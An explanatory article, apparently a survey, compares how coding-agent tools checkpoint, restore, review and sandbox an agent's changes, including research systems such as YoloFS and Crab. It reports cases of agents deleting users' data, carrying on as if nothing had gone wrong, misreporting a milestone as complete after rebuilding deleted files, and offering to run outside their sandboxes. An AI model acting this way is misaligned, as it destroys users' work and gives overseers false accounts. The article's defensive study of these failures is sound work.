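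Some tools avoid the mismatch by rewinding the conversation along with the files. Kiro's editor rewinds the conversation whenever the developer restores a checkpoint, so that the agent's context matches the files. Copilot CLI can rewind the conversation alone or with the files, but has no option to restore only the files. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, a restore in Gemini CLI brings back both and then offers the original tool call again, so the developer can run, change or ignore it. Docker Agent's restore commands, by contrast, change only files and leave every message in place.

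Restoring both the files and the conversation doesn't guarantee that they match if the file restore is incomplete. With file backups, rewinding the rename would remove the shell command from the conversation but leave the nine test files as the command had rewritten them. The model would have no record of why the tests use a name that the code doesn't. Claude Code shows its two options for restoring code only if its edit tools changed files after the selected point. If the agent made all its changes in a turn from the shell, the user can rewind the conversation but not the code.

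### Forking, and going forward again

A developer who wants to try another approach without losing the first conversation can fork it, which starts a new conversation from an earlier turn and leaves the original unchanged. Claude Code has a `/branch` command for this, and Kiro's editor has a "Fork conversation" button. Forking in Kiro never changes the files, so a conversation forked from before the rename would have no record of it, even though every file would already use `contact_phone`. Two conversations that share a folder can also overwrite each other's work, so developers who want both versions at once usually give each one its own worktree.

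A developer may also restore a checkpoint and then find that the discarded version was better. They can get it back only if the tool saved it first. Hermes and OpenCode both take a snapshot just before they restore, so the developer can reverse the restore. In Roo Code, a developer who restores only the files can switch back and forth between implementations, but restoring the files and the conversation together cannot be undone.

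GitHub warned in June 2026 that a rewind in Copilot CLI permanently deleted every later snapshot and message. VS Code asks for confirmation and then removes the later requests from the conversation. A developer who may want the current version again can commit it to a separate Git branch before restoring a checkpoint in tools like these.

### Noticing the mistake in time

The three-minute average in the earlier example holds only if the developer notices every bad turn. Suppose the quick check misses one bad turn in ten, or one turn in fifty overall, and each miss takes eight hours to sort out later. Checking and restoring then takes about 12.5 minutes a turn, compared with 11 for reading everything. The comparison favors reading because it assumes that readers miss nothing, but it shows that a restore button saves time only on the mistakes people find.

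A silent defect is a fault in the agent's output that no test, error message or visible failure reveals. The rename could easily contain one. Perhaps one of the nine test files checked a data file that the shop sends to a delivery company, whose software still expects the name `phone`. The agent's search-and-replace changed the test along with the code, so the test passes. A developer who runs the tests and opens the shop's website would have no reason to restore the checkpoint.

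Software can detect some faults without the developer watching. Anthropic's guide describes a pattern in which a program built on Claude Code rewinds the agent's files as soon as a condition is met, such as a failed validation. The program catches only the faults that its programmers thought to test for.

A restore discards more work the longer a fault goes unnoticed, because checkpoints are chronological. If the developer finds a fault in the rename after three more turns of good work, restoring the checkpoint from before the rename removes those turns too. Hermes can restore a single file from an old checkpoint, which helps when the fault is confined to that file. A rename spread over 15 files usually needs a new fix instead.

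A Cursor user's July 2026 report, *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint*, shows how quickly an agent can build on a mistake. The user reported that an agent wrote a test that ran against the project's real data folder and deleted all of it. About four minutes later, in the same session, the agent found source files missing, rebuilt them from scratch and reported its milestone as complete. The user noticed 49 minutes after the deletion, when they found that one part of the data was hollow. They asked Cursor to include files that Git ignores in its checkpoints.

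It is hard to establish how often developers restore checkpoints. Nous Research turned Hermes's checkpoints off by default, saying that "most users never use `/rollback`" and that the stored snapshots take up space, but it gives no figures. If few users do roll back, the agent may rarely make mistakes that warrant a restore, or users may prefer to ask it for a correction. Users may also fail to find the mistakes, which is the only one of these explanations that would count against Cline's argument.

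Restoring a checkpoint helps only if it can reverse the mistake, even when the developer sees the mistake at once. Cline's workflow automatically approves commands as well as edits, and agents use commands to reach databases and outside services. VS Code warns that its checkpoints don't reverse completed terminal commands, network requests or deployments. The argument for skipping prior approval is therefore much stronger for edits than for commands. In the rename, the developer could have let the agent make all 14 edits unattended and still asked it to stop before the migration and the request to the staging service.

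## The case for reviewing finished work as a whole

A developer who lets the agent make all its edits unattended still has to decide whether the result is good. Supporters of session-level review would have the developer read it once, as a single diff covering one session, a branch that several sessions worked on, or a pull request.

### Why wait for the agent to finish

Agents often replace their own work. Suppose the agent, early in the column rename, writes a 40-line function that accepts both `phone` and `contact_phone` so that old code keeps running. Ten minutes later it runs the migration, finds that nothing uses the old name any more, and deletes the function. A developer reviewing each edit would read the function, perhaps correct it, and then approve its removal, but the combined diff doesn't contain it.

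A developer who waits until the agent finishes isn't interrupted and doesn't read code that the agent later rewrote or deleted. In the rename as first described, the agent changed each place once, so the developer would read the same 14 hunks either way. But waiting would let them see the hunk in `columns.py` together with the one in `export.py` that needs it.

Reviewing only finished work saves more reading when several agents work at once. In April 2026 Cursor added a `/best-of-n` command that gives one task to several models, each in its own worktree, and compares the outcomes. With five models, a developer who approved every edit would read roughly five times as much code and discard four-fifths of it. It makes more sense to compare the results first and read only the best one.

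### Cursor's change of default

Cursor's makers moved toward session-level review in steps. *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, an update before version 3, made diffs inside the editor optional and by default showed them only in a separate review panel. It also removed a setting, so that committing always accepts any pending edits. In April, Cursor 3 added the Agents Window, a workspace for running many agents at once in different projects, in worktrees or on remote machines.

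Some users learned of the new default when the buttons disappeared. A staff member explained in *Why cursor3.0 no accept button?* that the agent's changes now applied automatically, and that a setting called Inline Diffs would bring back Keep All and Undo. By version 3.9.16, Cursor started in the Agents Window, which doesn't have that setting. Colin, in *(Almost) everything to do with Inline Diffs is gone from latest Cursor*, thought the missing setting was a bug until staff directed him to the older Editor Window. Inline Diffs still controlled the buttons in a build from late July, as Anuj_Rajput found in *Cursor chat is not giving the keep button similar to vscode*.

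In *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, a staff member told a paying customer that the new window puts session-level review first, but couldn't say when the old default might return. They suggested Plan mode, in which the agent changes no files until the developer has reviewed its plan. In October 2026 Cursor's forum still had an active thread asking for the earlier review tool.

Even with Inline Diffs on, Cursor writes edits to disk before the developer clicks Keep, so turning it off removes only the marks that show edits as pending and the button that reverses a single hunk.

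Anuj_Rajput also noticed that clicking Keep removed the Keep and Undo buttons but left the files in the review list. That would be correct if the list compares each file with its state before the session, since that diff would include all the session's changes, accepted or not.

### What VS Code kept

Microsoft has kept per-change control for some sessions and left it out of others, according to VS Code's documentation from November 2026:

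| Where the agent runs | What the developer reviews |
|---|---|
| Copilot harness, main editor window | Pending edits with Keep and Undo, or diffs |
| Claude or Codex harness, main editor window | Diffs of the saved changes |
| Agents window | Diffs in a Changes view |
| Remote machine | The diff of a pull request |
| Local harness, until February 2027 | Pending edits with Keep and Undo |

When Microsoft removes the Local harness, Copilot sessions in the main editor window will be the only ones with pending edits. Microsoft's documentation describes the list of these edits as experimental and says it might change or disappear. Copilot users can already replace the list with the small counter of changed files that Claude and Codex users see. But VS Code still shows the list by default, and Microsoft has announced no plan to remove Keep and Undo for Copilot.

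A developer whose session has only diffs can still discard selected changes through Git or ask the agent for a correction.

### Reading a whole session

In VS Code's main window, clicking the counter opens every changed file in one long scrolling diff. In the Agents window, a menu lets the developer choose which set of changes to read, and a separate group holds files outside the project, such as the agent's plans. As with pending edits, changes made outside the edit tools may not appear, so Microsoft tells developers to check Source Control too.

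The "Mark as Reviewed" control is most useful on a second reading. If the agent revises 3 of 15 files after the developer's comments, only those 3 lose their marks, so the developer can skip the other 12. But a skipped file can break if it depends on a revised one. For example, if the agent changes `CONTACT_PHONE` back to `PHONE` in `columns.py`, then `export.py` stops working but keeps its mark.

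Developers can also select lines of the diff in the Agents window, comment on them, and send all their comments to the agent together. The agent makes the edits and resolves each comment, which then disappears from the diff. Because the agent decides when it has dealt with a comment, the developer has to read the new code to see whether they agree. Publishing a comment on a GitHub pull request is a separate action and doesn't send it to the agent.

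Some of the newer tools show the program running. Cursor's remote agents record demos and take screenshots of their work, and since mid-2026 developers have been able to view these with the diff and merge the pull request in Cursor's iPhone app. GitHub's Copilot app shows the diff, a terminal and a browser preview side by side so that developers can try the program themselves. A demo covers only what the agent chose to run, so after the rename, a recording of the customer page could look perfect while the file for the delivery company was wrong.

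Reading a large diff in the editor can also be awkward. In *Diff-iculty seeing what's changing*, a user complained that they couldn't enlarge Cursor's review panel to fill the screen, show only the changed parts of the code or jump to the next change. These basic features help a reader get through a thousand lines, and their absence weakened the case for moving review into the panel.

### Asking a second model

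Developers can have another model read the diff before they do. In Copilot sessions, VS Code offers a reviewer called Rubber Duck, which uses a second model to criticize plans, code and tests but can't edit anything. The agent may consult it unprompted, or the developer can ask for a review. The harness then summarizes the criticism and decides what to do about it, so the system that produced the code also judges the objections to it. In March 2026, Zed added a button that sends a branch's diff to an agent for review.

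Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, can now check changes before the developer pushes them to GitHub, and can limit later reviews to new changes. According to Cursor, an average review now takes about 90 seconds instead of about 5 minutes and finds 0.62 bugs, up from 0.56. These figures don't measure how many bugs Bugbot missed.

A second reviewer helps most if it notices different things from the author, which isn't guaranteed when both are the same agent. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, 2026) found 928 GitHub conversations that began with an agent reviewing an agent's code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work. A different model might catch a leftover use of `phone` that the agent overlooked, but neither would be likely to know what the delivery company's software expects unless somebody had written it down in the project.

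### How often developers act on agents' comments

The results of two large GitHub studies differ widely. Zhong and colleagues collected 278,790 review conversations, each attached to a block of changed code, from 300 open-source projects. In many of them, the reviewer had proposed replacement code. The researchers counted a proposal as adopted if a later commit moved the line closer to it and the change survived into the merged code. By that test, developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 suggestions from agents and 56.5% of 25,673 from people.

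In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 comments by three agents in 341 Python projects. About 71% of the comment threads were marked "resolved" on GitHub (72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex).

Much of the gap probably comes from how each team defined success. Suppose an agent reviewing the rename points out an unhandled empty phone number and proposes a fix, but the developer fixes it another way. Cynthia and colleagues would count the comment as resolved, while Zhong and colleagues would count the suggestion as not adopted. The kind of comment doesn't explain the gap, because comments with ready-made code did better in the Python projects, at 75.5% against 64.6% for the rest.

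The "resolved" mark doesn't always show whether a developer took a comment's advice. A developer can set it to get rid of an unhelpful comment, and others take the advice but never set it. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions beneath unresolved comments and found that the developer had taken the advice in 114. In another 112, the developer replied that the code was that way on purpose, and in 67 the agent was wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined a sample of 383 rejected suggestions. The most common case was a wrong suggestion, at 28.7%, followed by the developer preferring a different fix, at 24.0%.

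On the stricter measure, developers adopted about one in six suggestions. They may have ignored many of the others without reading them, since 85 to 87% of the conversations that agents started ended after the first comment. A developer who adds a second model to save reading time also has to sort through its comments.

The figures apply only loosely to a developer checking an agent's session, because they come almost entirely from agents reviewing code posted under people's accounts. That includes code an agent wrote on somebody's own computer, which GitHub can't distinguish from code a person wrote. Of the 928 conversations where an agent openly reviewed an agent's code, 30.9% led directly to a related change in the merged code, compared with 24.5% when agents reviewed people's code and 47.6% when people reviewed people's code. The figures don't measure how many faults the reviewers failed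 to mention.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Pull requests test session-level review because maintainers judge the finished work before deciding whether to merge it. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found 567 pull requests, across 157 projects, with descriptions saying that Claude Code had generated them. They paired these with an equal number that the same developers had made in the same projects without that label. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the others.

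Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the developers' own went in without revision. Bug fixes were the most common change to the agent's work and were part of 47.7% of its revisions. So reviewing finished work does turn up real faults, at about the rate it does for code people write themselves. However, the pull requests date from February to April 2025, and a developer had probably looked over many of them before submitting them. Later studies disagree about whether maintainers accept agents' pull requests more or less often than people's.

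Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed agents' pull requests over a longer period. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's pull requests. Maintainers still merged agents' work several times faster than people's and discussed it less.

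The recorded reviewer of an agent's pull request may be the developer who gave the agent its task. Agarwal and colleagues found that this person was the only reviewer for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% for people's. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they count as an author checking their own work. The same question arises for session-level review in an editor, because the person reading the diff is nearly always the one who wrote the prompt.

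### What practitioners say for and against

The 3,100 "opinions" in the title of that study are blog articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026, randomly sampled from a larger collection. A language model labelled the passages about code review and attached a quotation to each label. The researchers then identified by hand the causes and effects the writers described. They treat the result as a theory for others to test, and warn that the sources include sales material and perhaps AI-written text.

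Writers who favor reviewing at a higher level complain that people can't read code as fast as agents produce it. If software handles routine line-by-line checks, they argue, reviewers can focus on whether a change does what was asked and fits the design. Some would match the depth of review to the risk, requiring a person's approval for a change to login code but only automated tests for a corrected label. The researchers' theory predicts that such a policy shortens waiting times, while sending every change to a person lengthens them.

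The main counterargument is that a team gradually stops understanding its own software. The researchers call this comprehension debt, and their theory predicts that it builds up even when reviewers pay close attention, if they attend only to purpose and design. One writer wrote, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish". The team may not notice until something breaks and nobody knows how that part works. Writers also worry that agents' tidy-looking code makes reviewers relax, and that junior developers no longer learn from detailed comments on their work.

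Several writers objected that reviewers have to guess why agent-written code is the way it is, because no person formed the intention behind it. This objection applies fully to a colleague who sees only the pull request, but less to a developer reviewing their own session, who wrote the request and can refer to the conversation.

The writers disagreed most about automated review. One said a commercial tool caught about 82% of planted bugs, while another said such tools catch style problems but miss faults that appear only under heavy load. Agarwal and colleagues left open in their theory how automated review affects code quality.

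### Faults found late, in large diffs

The paying customer complained that with session-level review, they couldn't tell whether the logic was broken until they had absorbed a huge diff. A writer in the practitioners' study called reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-generated code after the fact "miserable".

Finding a mistake late can waste a lot of work. Suppose the shop's developer next asks the agent to store the second phone number, and the agent first puts it in the `orders` table when it belongs in `customers`. The agent then builds a form, an export and a set of tests on that choice. Somebody reading the first edit could have stopped the agent after a few lines, but a developer who reviews the work at the end of the session has to send back nearly everything.

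Supporters can reply that most of the waste is the agent's time, which costs little. They can also point to Plan mode, where the developer would see the choice of table in the plan and could correct it before the agent wrote any code. But a plan won't reveal a mistake the agent makes while carrying it out, such as reversing a comparison. A person or a tool has to examine the code to find that, and finding it after forty minutes wastes little more than finding it after one, provided that later work doesn't build on it.

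The size of the diff is a harder problem, because it depends on how much the developer asked for and how much the agent added. Watanabe and colleagues classified 213 of the agent's merged pull requests by purpose and found that 39.9% had more than one, compared with 12.2% of a similar sample of pull requests written by people. In many cases the extra purpose was to add tests for the new code, which are easy to review alongside it. Unrelated tidying makes the diff longer and harder to follow, and size was one of the reasons maintainers gave for rejecting agents' pull requests.

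Developers can keep diffs readable by starting a new session for each task. If a diff has already grown too large, they can ask an agent to split it into separate commits and read those in order. Neither approach helps with a large task that is a single change, such as a rename across 200 files. In that case, a developer may do better to read a few representative hunks and search the whole project for exceptions.

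Working in a worktree limits the harm from finding a problem late, since the unfinished code stays off the main branch until the developer has read it. But worktrees on one computer often share a development database. If the agent had done the rename in a worktree, its migration would still have broken the developer's local server before anyone opened the diff.

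## The case for running the agent in a copy of the environment

A worktree separates only the project's files, so some developers and researchers want the agent to work in a copy of everything it can change. The agent's changes would reach the real environment only when a person releases them. They argue that reading hunks, restoring checkpoints and reviewing a finished diff all happen too late, because by then the agent has already changed the real files.

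Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. ("YOLO mode" means letting an agent run without asking permission.) In 207 of them, an agent had done damage or somebody had demonstrated an attack, and in 42% of those 207 the harm went beyond the project folder. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent. Where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People rarely post about uneventful sessions, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause damage.

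The reports also suggest why asking for permission first hasn't solved the problem. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed little about what the command would do. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, approves whatever that script contains.

### From a separate folder to a saved machine

The simplest copy is a worktree, which Cursor's `/worktree` command creates for an agent. If the agent did the column rename there, all 15 changed files would stay on the agent's branch, including the nine test files it rewrote from the shell. The new package would stay in the worktree too, if the project installs packages in its own folder. The developer could then merge the branch or delete the worktree.

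However, a shell command run in a worktree can write to any folder that the developer's account can write to. The worktree also shares its Git history with the original folder, and that history is stored in ordinary files. One report describes an agent that ran a delete command in the wrong folder and destroyed a project's `.git` folder, including at least 76 commits that nobody had pushed to a server.

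A container puts a stronger boundary around the agent. It is a group of running programs that the operating system confines to their own view of the files and of other running programs. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on saving and restoring agents' work, describes a system that sends every tool call to a long-running container, which limits the files a command can reach and the requests it can make of the operating system.

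How much a container protects depends on which files the developer gives it. If it has its own copy of the project, the rename's file changes stay inside the container. But if the developer connects the real project folder to work on the same files, a deletion inside the container deletes the real file.

Sandboxes, meaning containers and similar restricted environments, can also be too strict. Zhong, Liao and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Some agents then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and users who see that offer often enough may turn the sandbox off.

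Some sandboxes can save their whole state. E2B, a provider of cloud sandboxes, briefly pauses a sandbox, saves its files, memory and running processes, and lets it continue, according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a paper on the risks of rolling agents back. One snapshot can then be used to start several sandboxes in the same state.

Memory matters because a running program holds information that isn't in any file. If the agent had started a web server after the rename, restoring only the files would leave the server running the new code with the old files on disk.

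Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Crab* how much an agent loses without that information. They took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had solved, made each run fail once at a random point, and then tried to continue it. When they replayed the agent's recorded actions, 6% of the tasks succeeded if they recovered only the conversation, and 48% if they recovered the files too. With a live model, which could try to repair its surroundings, the figures were 28% and 34%. Starting again from the beginning always worked, but the median task took 1.55 times as long with the live model.

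These recoveries followed a crash that had wiped out every running program. A developer who undoes one turn on a working computer usually has less to rebuild.

### How YoloFS stages every write

A snapshot gives the developer a way back, but someone still has to notice that the agent did something wrong. YoloFS, the system that Zhong, Liao and colleagues built, tries to help with both. It is a filesystem, the part of an operating system through which programs read and write files, so it handles an edit tool, a shell command and an installation script in the same way. It works as follows:

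1. YoloFS runs each of the agent's commands inside a staged view of the whole disk. The command finds the usual files in the usual places but can't reach the real ones directly.
2. When a program opens a file to change it, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and sends the writes to the copy. If the program deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent from the view and leaves the real file alone.
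3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
4. If the agent decides that the changes are wrong, it can restore an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can go back to them if the restore was a mistake.
5. At the end, the user reviews the session's net changes. The user can commit them to the real disk (this is separate from a Git commit), abort the session, or leave them staged for later. The agent can't commit or abort.

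YoloFS also records every change in a journal. A snapshot is a marker in the journal, and YoloFS keeps the current view in a separate map, so more snapshots don't slow down ordinary reads and writes. OverlayFS, a Linux filesystem that developers can also use for staging, needs another layer for every snapshot. In the researchers' setup, it stopped working at about 50 snapshots.

Staging doesn't prevent harm from reads, because reading a password can't be undone. YoloFS therefore lets users set rules for particular files and folders, and asks them about any access the rules don't cover. Suppose the agent builds a project with a malicious package that tries to read the developer's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. A prompt to approve each command would show only a routine build. YoloFS would pause the build and ask whether the program may read that key.

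In the rename, YoloFS would show the agent the nine changed test files as soon as the search-and-replace command finished. The developer would later review them with the six files from the edit tool. YoloFS would also stage the list of packages and the new package, even if the package went into a folder outside the project. But a large package could add thousands of files to the review and hide the 15 that matter.

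Unlike a pending edit, the agent's version wouldn't reach the real test files until the developer committed the session. Until then, the developer could run it only inside the staged view.

The migration would probably escape. A database server is normally a separate program that writes its own files, so YoloFS wouldn't stage the new column name if the server ran outside the staged view. The other mechanisms have the same limit unless the copy has its own database. They also can't take back the request to the staging service. For the rest of the rename, they compare as follows:

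| Method | Nine test files | Installed package | Running programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worktree | On the agent's branch | Separate if it installs in the project folder | Shared with the developer |
| Container with its own project copy | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Snapshot of a whole sandbox | Separate and restorable | Separate and restorable | Separate and restorable |
| YoloFS | Staged and restorable | Staged and restorable | No restore of their memory |

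### Eleven destructive commands and 112 ordinary ones

Zhong, Liao and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects, each with a routine command that secretly did damage. A linter deleted source files, for example, and a packaging command deleted the code it had just packaged. In some projects the agent could find the harmful code by reading one short script, but in others it was behind several layers of scripts or inside a compiled program with no source code.

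The researchers ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS and compared it with three other terminal agents. They gave the agents no hint to look for damage. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and restored the earlier snapshot in 8 of the 11 projects. After running the linter, it found that two files were gone, reasoned that "this seems unusual for a linting tool", and restored the snapshot.

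In the other three projects, Claude Code accepted the damage because it looked like part of the task. An installation script replaced `config.json` and `.env` with production defaults, and the agent judged the new contents safe. YoloFS still held these changes back, so the user could have rejected them.

The second test used 112 ordinary tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. Some of the files were outside the project folder. A program answered the agents' permission prompts, always allowing the action and choosing "don't ask again" where it could. The two tests came out as follows:

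| Agent | 11 destructive commands | Success on 112 ordinary tasks | Interruptions per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 undone by the agent, 3 held for the user | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 10 did damage, 1 prompted a question | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked to leave its sandbox in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 10 did damage, 1 prompted a question | 96% | 1.3 |
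| Gemini CLI | 9 did damage, 2 never ran | 75% | 2.2 |

Codex did as well as YoloFS on the ordinary tasks. In the destructive ones, its sandbox stopped every command, but the approval prompt that followed showed only the command, not the damage it would do. A user who approved the command would have lost the files.

The count of interruptions somewhat favors YoloFS because it includes only the times an agent had to wait for the user. It leaves out the final review, where YoloFS moves much of the user's work. The three accepted cases depend entirely on that review, and a user who commits without reading the changes gets the production settings.

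The destructive projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and the paper gives one result for each agent and project. Two missing files are easy to spot in a short list, but after the package installation in the rename, an agent would have to find a deletion among perhaps thousands of new files.

### Saving a whole sandbox after every step

A developer who wants one restore point per turn can easily wait a second for a snapshot. An agent that undoes its own mistakes needs a snapshot after almost every command, and saving memory takes time. Wu and colleagues measured no more than 22 milliseconds to save the files with a filesystem designed for snapshots. Saving the memory of 16 programs at once, at 128 MB each, took 1.3 seconds, and 64 programs at 1 GB each took 47 seconds.

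The Crab system saves time by skipping unneeded snapshots. After each exchange between the model and the sandbox, it checks what changed in the operating system and saves the files, the running programs, both or nothing. It does this while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so it rarely delays the agent.

Crab looks at a command's effects because they are hard to tell from its text. About 60% of the tool calls in the researchers' recordings were shell commands, and only 5.3% of those contained the symbols that redirect output, for example to a file. A command that runs a Python script looks the same whether the script prints a number or deletes a folder.

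Daytona's description of Crab gives an example similar to the package install in the rename. An agent searches the code for an outdated function, which changes nothing, and then upgrades a package, which changes the sandbox. Crab needs to take a snapshot only after the upgrade. Across 100 exchanges with Claude Code, Crab took no snapshot after 87, saved only files after five, and saved both files and running programs after eight.

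Crab recovered every task correctly after a crash, and one crash per task added no more than 1.9% to the running time. On a machine with 96 sandboxes, saving everything after every exchange made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Much of that delay came from sandboxes competing for the same disk, so a developer running a single agent would gain less from Crab.

In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) made each snapshot smaller instead. In the runs they studied, an average step changed about 12.2% of the memory and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox saves files by freezing the current layer of changes and putting an empty one on top, and restores them by switching layers. For a running program, it keeps a frozen duplicate that shares the original's memory until one of them changes something. It also writes a copy to disk in the background, in case it has to remove the duplicate to free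 memory.

On average, DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save a step, which it did while the agent waited for the model, and 1.86 milliseconds to restore one. E2B, which the researchers ran on their own machine, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. In a test where agents tried many possible bug fixes and backtracked often, saving and restoring took up 41.5% of E2B's running time and 1 to 2% of DeltaBox's.

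DeltaBox restores files only inside the project it manages. For the rename, this means that if the package went into a system folder elsewhere in the sandbox, it would still be there after a rollback.

Lightweight snapshots also let an agent try several fixes from the same starting point. *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026), from DAPLab at Columbia University, describes StateFork, which gives agents this ability as a tool. The agent can test two repairs in separate branches and keep the better one.

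### Going back with a note about what failed

An agent that returns to an earlier state may repeat its mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores the project files and the conversation together and adds a short note about the failed attempt. The agent writes the note and decides when and how far to go back.

The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering assignments adapted from existing benchmarks. Each had between 5 and 12 requirements to meet in the same project. After every submission, a checker told the agent the first requirement it hadn't met. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agents that could only carry on from where they were completed 62.2% of the assignments, and agents with AgentRewind completed 87.8%.

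In one assignment, agents had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and build a catalog of sample files, six of them deliberately broken. The agents ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, and it "repaired" the six broken files by overwriting them.

The agent without AgentRewind tried to recreate the broken files, but its versions didn't match the originals. An agent that started over got the files back but lost its finished repairs, and it never met all the requirements in 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the catalog step. It finished the job because it kept its repairs and the note included a warning about the setting.

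The researchers also removed parts of AgentRewind one at a time, which amounts to a rough test of the choices that Cline offers when a developer restores a checkpoint:

- Restoring the files while keeping the whole conversation brought success down to 65.9%.
- Restoring the conversation but leaving the files as they were brought it down to 43.9%, lower than for agents that never went back.
- Restoring both without the note gave 51.2%.

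When the discussion was useful, Cline recommends restoring only the files. These results suggest that a short account of what went wrong helps more than the full record, so a developer who restores both the files and the discussion might benefit from including that account in the next prompt. However, the agent chose when to go back in the experiment, and developers may choose better moments.

The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that other researchers built, where AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%. The checker also gave the agents an advantage they wouldn't have in most developers' projects. If the rename had broken the delivery company's data file while all the tests passed, the agent would have had no reason to go back.

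### What a copy costs

Even a worktree takes some preparation. It starts from a commit, so it lacks the developer's uncommitted edits and the files that Git ignores, such as installed packages. YoloFS needs a recent version of Linux, so it can't run directly on a Mac. To save a copy of a sandbox's memory with Agent Sandbox, a project for Kubernetes, the system that manages containers across many machines, a developer first has to set up a Google cloud cluster with extra security software, which few people would do for a change as small as renaming a column.

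Saved states also take up space. Without limits, DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots. It can skip snapshots after read-only commands, which accounted for 77% of snapshots in one test, but a restore may then have to run those commands again.

Snapshots can also preserve passwords. Crabbox, a tool for running work on leased cloud machines, warns that its saved machines may include credentials from logs and caches. Users can't delete snapshots stored with Cloudflare, a cloud provider, but these expire 30 days after they are created or last used. Crabbox advises changing any password a snapshot may have captured.

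Working passwords inside the copy are a more immediate problem, because requests from the copy reach the same service as requests from the original. If the developer blocks the connection to the staging service, nothing leaves the copy, but the agent can't check whether other software accepts the new field name. A simulated service would avoid both problems, but somebody would have to build it and keep it accurate.

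Restoring an earlier state can make matters worse if the agent then repeats an action that outsiders have already seen. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, give the example of an agent that buys a laptop for a school. It saves its state, gets approval for one purchase and authorizes payment to a supplier. Then it returns to the saved state to compare another supplier. The restored files don't record the approval or the payment, so the agent might ask for approval again or order a second laptop. The researchers propose a separate record that the agent can't change, which the system would check before allowing a restore or merge.

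Finally, the developer has to bring the copy's changes back, and the original may have changed in the meantime. Git reports a conflict if the developer and the agent changed the same lines in different ways. As its paper describes it, YoloFS puts each staged file in its place when the user commits, so it could apparently overwrite edits the developer had just made to that file. Zhong, Liao and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other tools.

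Git can also merge two changes that don't work together. If the developer wrote a new report that reads the `phone` column while the agent was renaming that column in a worktree, the changes would touch different files and merge without a warning, but the report would fail when run. The agent's tests passed in a copy that didn't contain the report, so the developer has to run them again after the merge and add a test for the report if there isn't one.

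## Does restoring a checkpoint return the project files to where they were?

When an agent works directly in the project folder, a developer who hasn't read its changes depends on the checkpoint to undo them. A restore can leave some of the agent's changes in place and can also remove changes the agent didn't make. Toolmakers document both limits, and users of Cursor and Google's Antigravity have reported failures that go well beyond those limits.

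### Changes that edit-tool tracking misses

Claude Code and the Kiro editor copy a file only when one of their edit tools changes it, so a rewind would leave the new column name in the nine test files that the agent rewrote from the shell. Kiro also doesn't track changes made by MCP tools, even tools built to edit files.

A rewind does sometimes undo a shell command's changes. According to Anthropic's guide, this happens when an edit tool has also modified the same file in the main conversation, because the saved copy is of the whole file. Suppose the agent had corrected one of the nine test files with its edit tool and then run the search-and-replace. A rewind would restore that file and leave the other eight rewritten. If the agent had run the search-and-replace first, the saved copy would already contain `contact_phone`, and the rewind would restore that version.

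Agents can also pass work to subagents, which handle part of a task in a separate conversation. Subagents use the same edit tools, but Claude Code leaves their edits out of the session's checkpoints unless the subagent is running a skill (a packaged set of instructions) in the foreground during the developer's own turn. If the main agent had handed all 14 edits to an ordinary subagent, a rewind would restore none of the six files.

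Claude Code also skips linked files when it restores a checkpoint. A symbolic link is a file that points to another path, and a hard link is a second name for the same stored contents, so writing to either can change a file that other projects use. Before version 2.1.216, a rewind wrote and deleted through such links. Newer versions show the user how many linked files they skipped, but list the names only in a debug log that the user has to turn on before the restore. Users are most likely to see this with personal settings files linked into a project, or with packages installed by pnpm, a JavaScript package manager that hard-links files into place.

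VS Code's list of pending edits also misses changes made by shell commands. To show an edit as pending, the editor needs the file's earlier text. It can notice afterward that a command has changed a file on disk, but by then the earlier text is gone unless something saved it. If a developer clicked Undo on all six files listed after the rename, the list would be empty, but nine test files would still use the new name.

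### Files that a shadow repository leaves out

A shadow Git repository includes changes made by shell commands, because it records the whole folder. Cline tells users that its checkpoints "capture everything, including files not tracked by Git". That phrase could cover either or both of the categories that Atlassian's *Git ignore* distinguishes: untracked files, which nobody has staged or committed yet, and ignored files, which Git is configured to leave out. A shadow repository can easily include untracked files, but most of the tools, including the agent described in Kilo Code's *Checkpoints*, skip ignored ones.

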